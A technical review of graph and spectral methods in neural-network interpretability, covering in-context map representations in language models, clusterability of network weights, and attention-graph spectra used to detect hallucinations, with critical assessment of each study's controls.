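In their 2025 paper on low-frequency bias, Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the model to minimise anything. They assume that every attention layer mixes four patterns, in which a word attends to earlier copies of itself, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words, or to the first token. Within each pattern, a word receives attention roughly in proportion to how often it has appeared.

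As the text grows, the activations of each word x then settle on a single vector z_x at every layer. Attention to neighbours replaces this vector by

Σ π_y z_y / Σ π_y

where both sums run over the neighbours y of x, and π_y is how often the walk visits y. The last two patterns add the same vector to every word, so they don't affect the map. If a word gives weight a to itself and b to its neighbours, one layer multiplies each mode by

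a + b(1 − μ)

where μ is the mode's eigenvalue in the normalised Laplacian of a graph whose edges are reweighted by visit frequency. For the two modes that draw the grid, μ is about 0.28. If a and b are both 0.3, a layer multiplies these modes by 0.52 and a mode with μ = 1 by 0.3. After ten layers, the more jagged mode has shrunk to 0.4% of its original size relative to the smooth ones.

On a grid, each word must also attend to itself. A chessboard pattern, with opposite signs on neighbouring words, has μ = 2, so attention to neighbours alone flips its sign at each layer without shrinking it relative to the constant signal. The pattern would then last longer than the smooth modes that draw the grid. With these numbers, the smooth modes last longer if a is more than about 0.14 times b.

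The main theorem allows nonlinear functions between the attention layers, provided they don't amplify jagged modes enough to cancel this advantage. The ratio of the jagged part of the representation to the smooth part then goes to zero as first the length of the text and then the number of layers goes to infinity. The energy falls but doesn't vanish because the jagged modes die out and the remaining smooth modes have low but nonzero energy. When Yang and colleagues rescaled the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B to the same total size at every layer, the overall energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest modes rose.

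The predicted eigenvectors look much like the measured components for the grid, although Yang and colleagues compare them only by eye. They also report that the four attention patterns account for more than 70% of the attention in real models, but the theory assumes these patterns without explaining how a model produces them. The result for the days of the week is also hard to explain. The new ring linked days that are not adjacent in the calendar, so the calendar circle is jagged on the new graph and should have faded, but it was still the strongest structure at layer 21.

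They also replaced 1% of the steps in the walk with jumps to random words. Given a long enough text, the model stopped predicting such jumps. The theory predicts this, but simple counting would give the same result, because on the grid a particular wrong word follows a given word about once in 1,600 steps, while each true neighbour follows it at least a quarter of the time.

### Copying and mixing

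A well-known mechanism could solve the task without a map. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. (A head is one of the parallel attention units in a layer.) A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position. An induction head then attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current word and predicts the word there. If "bird" once followed "apple", the pair predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, this prediction is always valid.

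Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested this by switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the first two components |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | Still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, lowered accuracy only to about 85%. With the induction heads switched off, the model kept its map but lost most of its ability to predict the next word, so a good map is not enough for good predictions.

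The map may come from the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. To show that this mixing is enough to produce the map, Arditi gave the 16 words random 4,096-dimensional vectors, then added the average of the neighbours' vectors to each word's vector. After this single step, a PCA plot of the vectors showed a clear grid.

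The Laplacian's eigenvalues show why one step is enough. The step multiplies each mode by 2 − μ, where μ is now the mode's eigenvalue in the normalised Laplacian of the ordinary grid. The two modes that reproduce the grid when plotted together grow by a factor of 1.78, while the chessboard pattern disappears. Those two modes' share of the variance between words rises from 13% to more than a third, making them the leading components. The step is in effect one layer of the update that Yang and colleagues assume, with equal weight on the word and its neighbours.

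Simple mixing thus reproduces the final geometry but not its timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes visible only after many words. Arditi acknowledges this gap and also acknowledges that real heads transform a vector before adding it.

### A side effect or part of the mechanism

Arditi concludes that the map is a by-product of the copying circuit. Ransome's March 2026 blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, disputes part of this conclusion. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that held the map lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads left accuracy at 28%, and removing the map as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing.

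This is evidence that the directions holding the map matter, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 usually contain less than 0.1% of the variance, whereas PCA picks the directions with the most. Removing the PCA directions may hurt because they contain a lot of information about the words, whether or not the model uses the distances between words. A fairer control would remove other directions with similar variance, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did for intruder dimensions.

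Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and inference about the graph happen in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that switched between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When the two walks made up equal shares of the text, PCA showed the grid and the ring in perpendicular subspaces. They also took the average difference between grid and ring activations and added five times this vector to the activation at the last word of a ring text. This closed 45% of the gap between the model's predictions on ring and grid texts, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

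Their evidence that the model makes inferences about the whole graph is less convincing. They found that the model needs more text to learn the grid than the ring, and they argue that copying would not produce this difference. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so copying would also require seeing more pairs on the grid. In another test, they transplanted activations from a grid text into a ring text, which raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never followed the current word in the ring text. The transplanted activations came from a text where those pairs could occur, so this doesn't show that the model inferred unseen links. In their results, the ring's normalised energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew, although a better map should lower it.

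### Predicting after a delay

A model can predict the next word in a walk by copying, so success at this task doesn't show whether it uses the map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which the model has to use the graph later. They call a representation inert in a given context if it is readable from the activations but plays no causal role in the response. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. The graphs were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

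Their simplest test changes only where the walk appears. In the prefilled condition, the walk begins the model's own answer, and the model continues it directly. In the instruction condition, the walk is in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separate it from the answer. The models reliably named a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition.

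The map was equally good in both conditions, or slightly better in the instruction condition. Lepori and colleagues checked this with normalised Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances in the activations and on the graph. Lengthening the walks to 1,500 words didn't close the gap. A copying circuit would explain the failure, because the last token before the answer is now a formatting token instead of a word from the walk, so the circuit has nothing to match.

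### Applying a rule to the map

In their other task, adaptive world modelling, the model must apply a rule to the graph. After the walk, the prompt gives several examples of the rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two steps below the first on the grid, and the model has to complete a new pair. The prompt never describes the rule in words, and for two-step rules the two words in a pair never appear next to each other in the walk.

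On the four-by-four grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy for both one-step and two-step rules. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so most of the difficulty was in using the graph rather than working out the rule.

Guessing explains much of the 40%. For a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour shown in the walk, so choosing one at random gives 31–33% on the grids and 52–53% on the lines. Lepori and colleagues give no such baseline for the two-step rule, but elimination also narrows the choices on the small grid. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time.

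The map was also worse in the examples, where it was needed. The same words had a higher normalised energy there than in the walk. Mixing with the preceding word would produce this difference, because the words before them in the examples are generally not their neighbours on the graph. The failure may therefore have two parts, with the model neither using the map formed during the walk nor carrying it over to the examples.

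Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid, and that the examples map one position to another, helped, but they still made mistakes. Only the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the results show that the models failed to use the graph reliably, but not whether they had formed a map.

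### The same map with better answers

A model that fails this task can succeed with a different prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own random walk and examples of the rule, on a graph of the same shape but with the fruit names in different places. Accuracy rose for all three sizes of the language model Qwen3 on all five graph shapes, and the improvement extended to nine models from seven families.

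The map of the final graph hardly changed with the number of demonstrations that came before it. Its normalised energy stayed about the same, and so did a linear probe's accuracy at identifying which words were neighbours. The energy therefore indicates whether a map is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

The map did move to a different subspace, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read it in prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing a random subspace of the same size. The difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the model relied on the map more in those prompts. They point out that this control doesn't compare the map with other information relevant to the task. Accuracy also improved when the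 demonstrations used graphs of a different shape, so some of the benefit may come from the model learning what kind of task it is.

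## The network's own weights treated as a graph

The graphs so far were based on training pairs, facts and prompts from outside the network. A network is itself a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. If this graph falls into groups with few strong links between them, each group might do a separate job, and researchers could study the network one part at a time. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trained networks divide this way, using only the weights.

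### Scoring a division

Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the weight between them. Spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian then divides the neurons into k groups, normally 12. The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the division:

n-cut = sum over groups of (edge weight leaving the group) / (total degree of its neurons)

Filan and colleagues call a network clusterable if its n-cut is low. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leads to other groups.

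For example, six neurons in three layers might form two chains, a₁–a₂–a₃ and b₁–b₂–b₃. All four edges within the chains have weight 1, and a weak edge of 0.2 links a₂ to b₃. The degrees are 1, 2.2 and 1 in the first chain and 1, 2 and 1.2 in the second, so each chain's degrees add up to 4.2. Separating the chains gives an n-cut of 0.2/4.2 + 0.2/4.2 ≈ 0.095, while cutting off a₃ alone gives 1/1 + 1/7.4 ≈ 1.14. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, 0.083, is a lower bound on the n-cut of any division into two groups.

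A low n-cut can also come from having few strong weights, wherever they are. If a₂–b₃ and b₂–b₃ swap weights, the best division separates b₁ and b₂ from the rest, with an n-cut of 0.123. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

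Their main test networks had four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small images. They also tested convolutional networks, where each node is a channel (one filter's output across the whole image). Pruning set 90% of the weights to zero. The table gives averages over five networks for each setting.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
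|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the fully connected networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. Training lowered the n-cut slightly, and pruning and dropout lowered it further. But even at an n-cut of 8.35, about 70% of an average group's edge weight leads out of the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work that used four clusters, calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

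The VGG trained without dropout was far less clusterable than its shuffles. Six published ImageNet classifiers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the difference could be tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, against 4.185 for its shuffles, a difference of 1.4%. Filan and colleagues also retrained some networks whose n-cut was nearly zero, because a few almost disconnected neurons seemed to be responsible. Retraining was a sensible precaution, but it shows how easily a few neurons can determine the score.

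Clusterability seems to accompany learning, even when the network only memorises random data. Networks that could not learn a dataset of random images with random labels had n-cuts after pruning that matched those of their shuffles. When the random dataset was small enough to memorise, each of the ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

Much of the extra clusterability in pruned networks comes from which weights survive pruning, rather than from how large they are. The 2020 paper tested this by shuffling only the nonzero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, this pattern accounted for about two thirds of the difference in clusterability between the trained networks and networks with all their weights shuffled. Of ten networks trained without dropout on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, six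 were not significantly more clusterable than the pattern alone would predict.

### Rewarding clusterability

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the loss. Training could lower these eigenvalues by rescaling ReLU units, which doesn't change what the network computes. In the six-neuron network, for example, multiplying the weight into a₂ by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 lowers the n-cut from 0.095 to 0.006. To prevent this, the researchers reset the overall size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every training step.

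They tested the penalty on small networks that classified shrunken images of digits. With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks more clusterable than all their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. The paper describes the loss in accuracy as small, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which means over 50% more errors. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall and the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but this was still above the shuffled versions' average of 8.14.

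A method that needs less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups at random, multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6, and multiplied those within groups by 4.6. After training and pruning, the MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks. Because the groups were set before training, the low n-cut may simply be left over from the starting weights.

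### Deleting clusters

A group of strongly connected neurons need not have a function of its own. Some evidence that connectivity and function are linked comes from networks trained on images of two digits side by side. If the label is the last digit of the sum of two different digits, a network can process the halves separately before combining them. Pruned networks trained on this task had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 8.92 for networks that saw two digits of the same class and only had to name it. With pictures of clothing, the networks that saw different halves had the higher n-cut, although it was still further below the n-cut of their shuffled versions than it was for the same-class networks.

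Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters' function more directly. They deleted the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from deleting 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The Fisher statistic in the table is above 0.98 if, for unusually many clusters, deleting the cluster does more damage than deleting the random groups. The effect measure is above 1 if deleting clusters does more damage on average.

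| Network, clustered by weights | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

An effect measure of 1.21 means a cluster does about 50% more damage than a random group, and 0.68 means it does about half the damage of one. The Fisher statistic gives extra weight to the most damaging clusters, so it can be high even when the typical cluster is unimportant. Spectral clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups, but a cluster picked at random could easily be unimportant.

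The clusters did not specialise in particular classes either. On average, deleting a cluster hurt performance more evenly across classes than deleting a random group of neurons did. Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the neurons in a cluster together. In two ImageNet networks, these images excited the weight-based clusters about 10% more strongly than similar images excited random groups, but the three smaller networks showed no such advantage. Clusters based on correlated activity showed a much larger advantage in the CIFAR-10 network, but this is partly expected, because neurons that tend to be active together are easier to excite with one image.

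### Similar inputs or similar effects

Whether two neurons have the same function depends on how we define function. Suppose two neurons both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other the score for 9. We would group them together based on what activates them, but not based on their effect on the output.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) studied clusters of neurons in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. They measured similarity between neurons in four ways, each with and without normalisation. The two upstream measures compare how neurons' activity varies across images and how sensitive they are to each pixel. The two downstream measures compare how neurons affect the outputs and how they jointly affect the loss, the latter using second derivatives with respect to activity. For each measure, they searched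 for the clusters whose internal similarity most exceeded what chance would produce.

Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. Untrained networks had the same mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly. A graph of weights includes both incoming and outgoing connections, so its clusters need not match either notion of function.

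Dropout strengthened clusters more than any other kind of regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. They had expected it to weaken clusters by spreading functions over many neurons. They conclude that dropout produces groups of nearly identical neurons, perhaps so that one can stand in for another. This may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan's experiments. If so, the lower n-cut reflects redundancy rather than a division of labour.

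### Choosing different nodes

All these methods assume that neurons are the right nodes. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and one feature may be spread over many neurons. The choice of axes can also hide a clear division. If the six-neuron network has no nonlinear functions, rotating its hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjusting the next weights to compensate leaves its output unchanged. But every neuron then has strong connections to both neurons in the next layer, and the lowest possible n-cut rises from 0.095 to 0.95.

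*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) replaces neurons with directions computed from two spectra. The method (LIB) works backwards through the layers from the output.

1. It finds the eigenvectors of the layer's activation covariance, drops those with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to equal variance.
2. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how each direction affects the next layer, for every example. It stacks these matrices and takes the singular directions of the result.
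3. It drops directions that hardly affect the next layer and scales the others by their singular values.

The remaining directions become the nodes. The edges measure how much one direction contributes to another in the next layer, and a standard clustering algorithm searches for modules. Step 2 removes a weakness of the activation covariance, which ranks a direction highly if it varies a lot, even if later layers don't use it.

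The new nodes can be sparsely connected without being meaningful. If the inputs to the linear six-neuron network are uncorrelated and have equal variance, LIB produces two completely separate chains. But each chain responds almost equally to both original inputs, because the singular directions lie about 42 degrees from the original axes.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with principal components on toy models. In five transformers trained on modular addition, principal components gave about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layers, while LIB gave three. LIB needed fewer edges to preserve accuracy across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feedforward layer in only three. LIB's directions did not match single wave frequencies more consistently than principal components did, and the modules separated the frequencies clearly in only some models.

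The results were better for small CIFAR-10 classifiers. In one, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the direction to tell the categories apart, though some increase is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer.

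The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) did not make language models easier to understand. In GPT-2 small, the four leading directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning. They could remove 80–95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase, and principal components did almost as well. They found no evidence of modules.

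They suggest this happens because language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A layer with 768 dimensions has at most 768 perpendicular directions, so no choice of eigenvectors could give each of several thousand features its own node.

### Learning the parts instead

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. The aim is to use only a few components for each input. Training finds the components, so unlike singular directions, they need not be perpendicular. The method also penalises singular values to keep each component simple.

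This method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. It could also handle slightly larger models, though still small ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) reports that a newer method, VPD, can decompose a language model into parts. The paper uses these parts, rather than neurons or eigenvectors, as the nodes of attribution graphs, which trace how the parts contribute to the model's output. According to the paper, the method will probably need further improvement as researchers apply it to larger models and discover new problems.

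## Attention maps treated as graphs to detect false answers

Each attention head forms a new graph for every text, whereas the network's weights form one fixed graph. The nodes of an attention graph are tokens, and the weight of an edge from one token to another is the share of the first token's attention that goes to the second. Several research groups have used the spectra of these graphs to detect hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the source text. Their detectors often work fairly well on the model that supplied the training examples. However, some of them use much less of the graph than their names suggest.

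### A Laplacian for every head

Suppose a head reads three tokens and produces an attention map with the rows

(1, 0, 0)
(0.6, 0.4, 0)
(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)

Each row shows how one token divides its attention, so the entries in a row sum to 1. The third token, for example, has an edge of weight 0.7 to the first token, an edge of weight 0.1 to the second, and a loop of weight 0.2 to itself. Entries above the diagonal are zero because the model is causal, meaning that a token cannot attend to later tokens.

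Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, computed a Laplacian D − A for every such map A. Their D holds the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens (0.77, 0.25 and 0.2 in the example), unlike the D in the Laplacian of an undirected graph. The method, LapEigvals, takes the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers with PCA, and trains a logistic classifier to recognise false answers.

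They tested it on three models answering questions from six datasets, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the answers were correct. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that the detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Eigenvalues of A, average | Eigenvalues of D − A, average | Eigenvalues of D − A, range |
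|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.791–0.889 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.693–0.832 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.777–0.872 |

The Laplacian version did better than the plain attention eigenvalues in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Binkowski and colleagues also report that in Llama-3.1-8B, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between false and correct answers to trivia questions in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for attention eigenvalues. The 80% may belong to a different measure, because the corresponding plot shows an older score based on the logarithms of the attention eigenvalues. With nearly 8,000 questions, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so neither percentage shows how useful a typical head is.

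### What the eigenvalues contain

The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which the 2025 paper mentions as a way to save computation. This property also determines what the detector can measure. Each eigenvalue is the average attention that a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus its attention to itself. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.77 − 1 ≈ −0.23, 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

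The eigenvalues contain no information about the wider structure of the graph. Suppose the third token moves 0.1 of its attention from the first token to the second, and the fourth token moves 0.1 from the second to the first. The edges change, but every eigenvalue stays the same. The method was motivated by the idea that hallucinations might come from bottlenecks in the flow of information. Laplacian eigenvalues can reveal such bottlenecks in an undirected graph, but these eigenvalues cannot, because they do not record which later tokens attend to which earlier ones.

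A year later, some of the same researchers made this consequence explicit in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026). They call the average attention a token receives its sink score. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from later tokens although it carries little meaning. The strongest one is usually the marker at the start of the text.

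The Laplacian version can miss this sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never positive. If it receives 90% of all attention, its eigenvalue is about −0.1. A token that receives almost no attention and gives 2% of its own attention to itself ranks higher, with an eigenvalue of about −0.02. In a long text, the detector may therefore discard the strongest sink's eigenvalue.

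### SinkProbe

The 2026 paper's detector, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction and gives the largest sink scores from each head to a logistic classifier. Across seven datasets and four models, it beat the Laplacian version in 26 of 28 combinations. The average improvement for each model was only 0.01 to 0.02, and many individual differences were smaller than the variation between test splits.

The signal was concentrated in a few sink scores. When Binkowski and colleagues penalised the classifier for using many of them, it kept only 1–4%. The top sink was nearly always in the prompt, but lower-ranked sinks were often in the generated answer, especially for maths problems.

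A sink's effect also depends on its value vector, the vector a token passes to the tokens that attend to it. A head sums these vectors, weighted by attention, so a sink with a short value vector receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the output. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the useful sinks are those with long value vectors. Their evidence is indirect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layers that mattered most to the classifier were often those where attention outputs were larger for false answers than for correct ones, but some layers did not fit this pattern.

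They caution that sink scores only correlate with hallucinations. To test for causation, they suggest changing how sinks form, for instance by switching off attention heads, and checking whether the model hallucinates less.

### Connecting the answer to the prompt

Topological divergence depends on which tokens are linked. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) ignores the direction of attention and gives each pair of tokens a distance of 1 minus the attention between them. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero, then finds the links with the smallest total length that connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. That total length is the divergence.

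If the first token in the example is the prompt and the other two are the answer, the answer tokens are 0.4 and 0.3 from the prompt and 0.9 from each other. Linking both directly to the prompt gives the smallest total distance, 0.7. A high divergence means the answer has weak links to the prompt, so the method suits answers that are supposed to rely on supplied documents.

The TOHA detector averages the divergence per answer token over at most ten attention heads, which it selects using a small set of labelled answers. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.96 on reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) but only 0.60 on news summaries. Some of the same heads separated false from faithful answers on several datasets, so the method needs little retraining for a new dataset.

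Binkowski and colleagues included topological divergence in their 2026 comparison, using it as input to the same kind of classifier. Averages over the seven datasets are:

| Model | Laplacian eigenvalues | Topological divergence | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.778 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.830 |

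Using the links between tokens gave no advantage over measuring how much attention each token receives. The comparison was not well suited to topological divergence, though, because most of these questions come without a supporting document. Attention sinks also affect the divergence. If 90% of every answer token's attention goes to the first prompt token, each answer token can connect to the prompt over a distance of 0.1, whether or not the answer uses the rest of the prompt.

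### Symmetrised graphs and valid proofs

Another way to account for the wider graph is to average A with its transpose, which gives an undirected graph with an ordinary Laplacian. In the example, the edges between different tokens have weights 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05, and the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.42 and 0.98. These eigenvalues depend on all the edges together, and each token's attention to itself cancels out.

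Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, used this Laplacian to test whether mathematical proofs are valid. The method averages the graphs of all heads in a layer and computes several measures from the result. These include the second-smallest eigenvalue and the share of the activations' squared length that lies along the half of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A threshold on a single measure then classifies the proof as valid or invalid.

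The test used 454 proofs in the formal language Lean and seven language models. Accuracy was 82.8–85.9% when Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold without using the test proofs. Always answering "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time. Activations varied more smoothly over the attention graph in valid proofs than in invalid ones.

It is much less certain that the method detects valid reasoning. The 154 proofs originally labelled valid were written by people and the 300 labelled invalid by models, so differences in style could explain much of the result. Noël ran two controls:

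- Among 32 proofs written by models, half of them judged valid, the second-smallest eigenvalue separated the two groups, but the other measures did not do so significantly.
- Deleting steps from human proofs or inserting wrong lemmas made the activations more jagged. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 to 3.3 in the main test.

The second control is the better evidence, because it keeps the original author's style, although deleting steps also changes a proof's length.

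The labels are another problem. When the method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël re-examined the proof and often changed the label, reasoning that Lean can reject sound proofs for technical reasons such as a timeout. The concern is reasonable, but checking disagreements in only one direction favours the method. An audit of 51 relabelled proofs found that 13.7% were incomplete and contained a statement by the model that it had failed.

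The effect was strongest for single-step proofs, at 6.7 standard deviations, and weakest for proofs with seven or more steps, at 1.3. This pattern also suggests that the method partly detects something simpler than reasoning, because a measure of reasoning should not work best on the proofs that involve the least of it. On informal solutions to maths problems, the difference fell to 0.78 standard deviations, and accuracy on a balanced set was 68.4%.

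The measure may still be useful for choosing between proofs. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each problem, picking the attempt with the smoothest activations solved 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for picking the one the model gave the highest probability and 22.4% for picking at random.

### Independent tests

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, reimplemented Noël's four measures and the Laplacian eigenvalue method and tested them on six models and six benchmarks of questions and maths problems. Khazem's own method, which describes the whole spectrum with functions from physics, beat Noël's measures by an average of 2.4 AUROC points and the eigenvalue method by 6.5, so Noël's measures were about four points ahead of the eigenvalue method. But Khazem describes the eigenvalue method as using a symmetrised graph, although the original method does not, so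 the comparison may not have tested the original.

Khazem also reports that the eigenvalues repel one another when answers are correct, as in a random matrix, and are spaced more independently when answers are false. However, Khazem notes that the direction of the deviation score differs between maths and other tasks. On maths benchmarks, correct answers have spectra closer to the random-matrix pattern, which implies that on some other tasks false answers are closer to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pattern is a general sign of sound reasoning.

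A more basic problem is that answer length alone can help identify false answers. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found that length gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, because its false answers tend to be much longer. The AUROC was 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Attention spectra also change with length. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives an average of 0.61 in a text of three tokens and 0.13 in a text of 30, although the head follows the same rule in both.

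When Dahlem and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, detection scores fell by up to 0.28. Some signal remained, but it differed between datasets. False answers were associated with bottlenecks in the attention graph on HaluEval and with attention that was spread too widely on MedHallu. Determining which pattern indicates a false answer therefore requires labelled examples.

Their models read answers supplied with the datasets, while the models in the studies by Binkowski and colleagues generated their own. The figure of 0.96 therefore does not apply directly to those studies, but they would still need a similar control for length. Noël did check the effect of length, and accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% in each fifth of the proofs when grouped by length.

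Dahlem and colleagues also prove that a measure cannot detect the direction of attention if it stays the same when the attention map is transposed. The eigenvalues of a symmetrised graph are one such measure. They say LapEigvals is another, but this does not fit the method's definition, under which transposing the example changes the values from −0.23, −0.15 and 0 to 0, 0.1 and 0.13.

### Moving to another model

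A practical detector should also work on models it was not trained on. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHORD* with eight models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third, using seven benchmarks that included coding and the use of software tools.

| Method | Needs training? | Average AUROC on unseen families |
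|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | Yes | 0.49–0.51 |
| Perplexity of the answer | No | 0.64–0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning | No | 0.69–0.72 |
| CHORD | Yes | 0.79–0.83 |

LapEigvals did no better than chance, and three other trained detectors, which use activations rather than attention, were barely better. The LapEigvals result is unsurprising because its classifier assigns a weight to each head's features, and a head in Llama may not have the same function as the head in the same position in Qwen.

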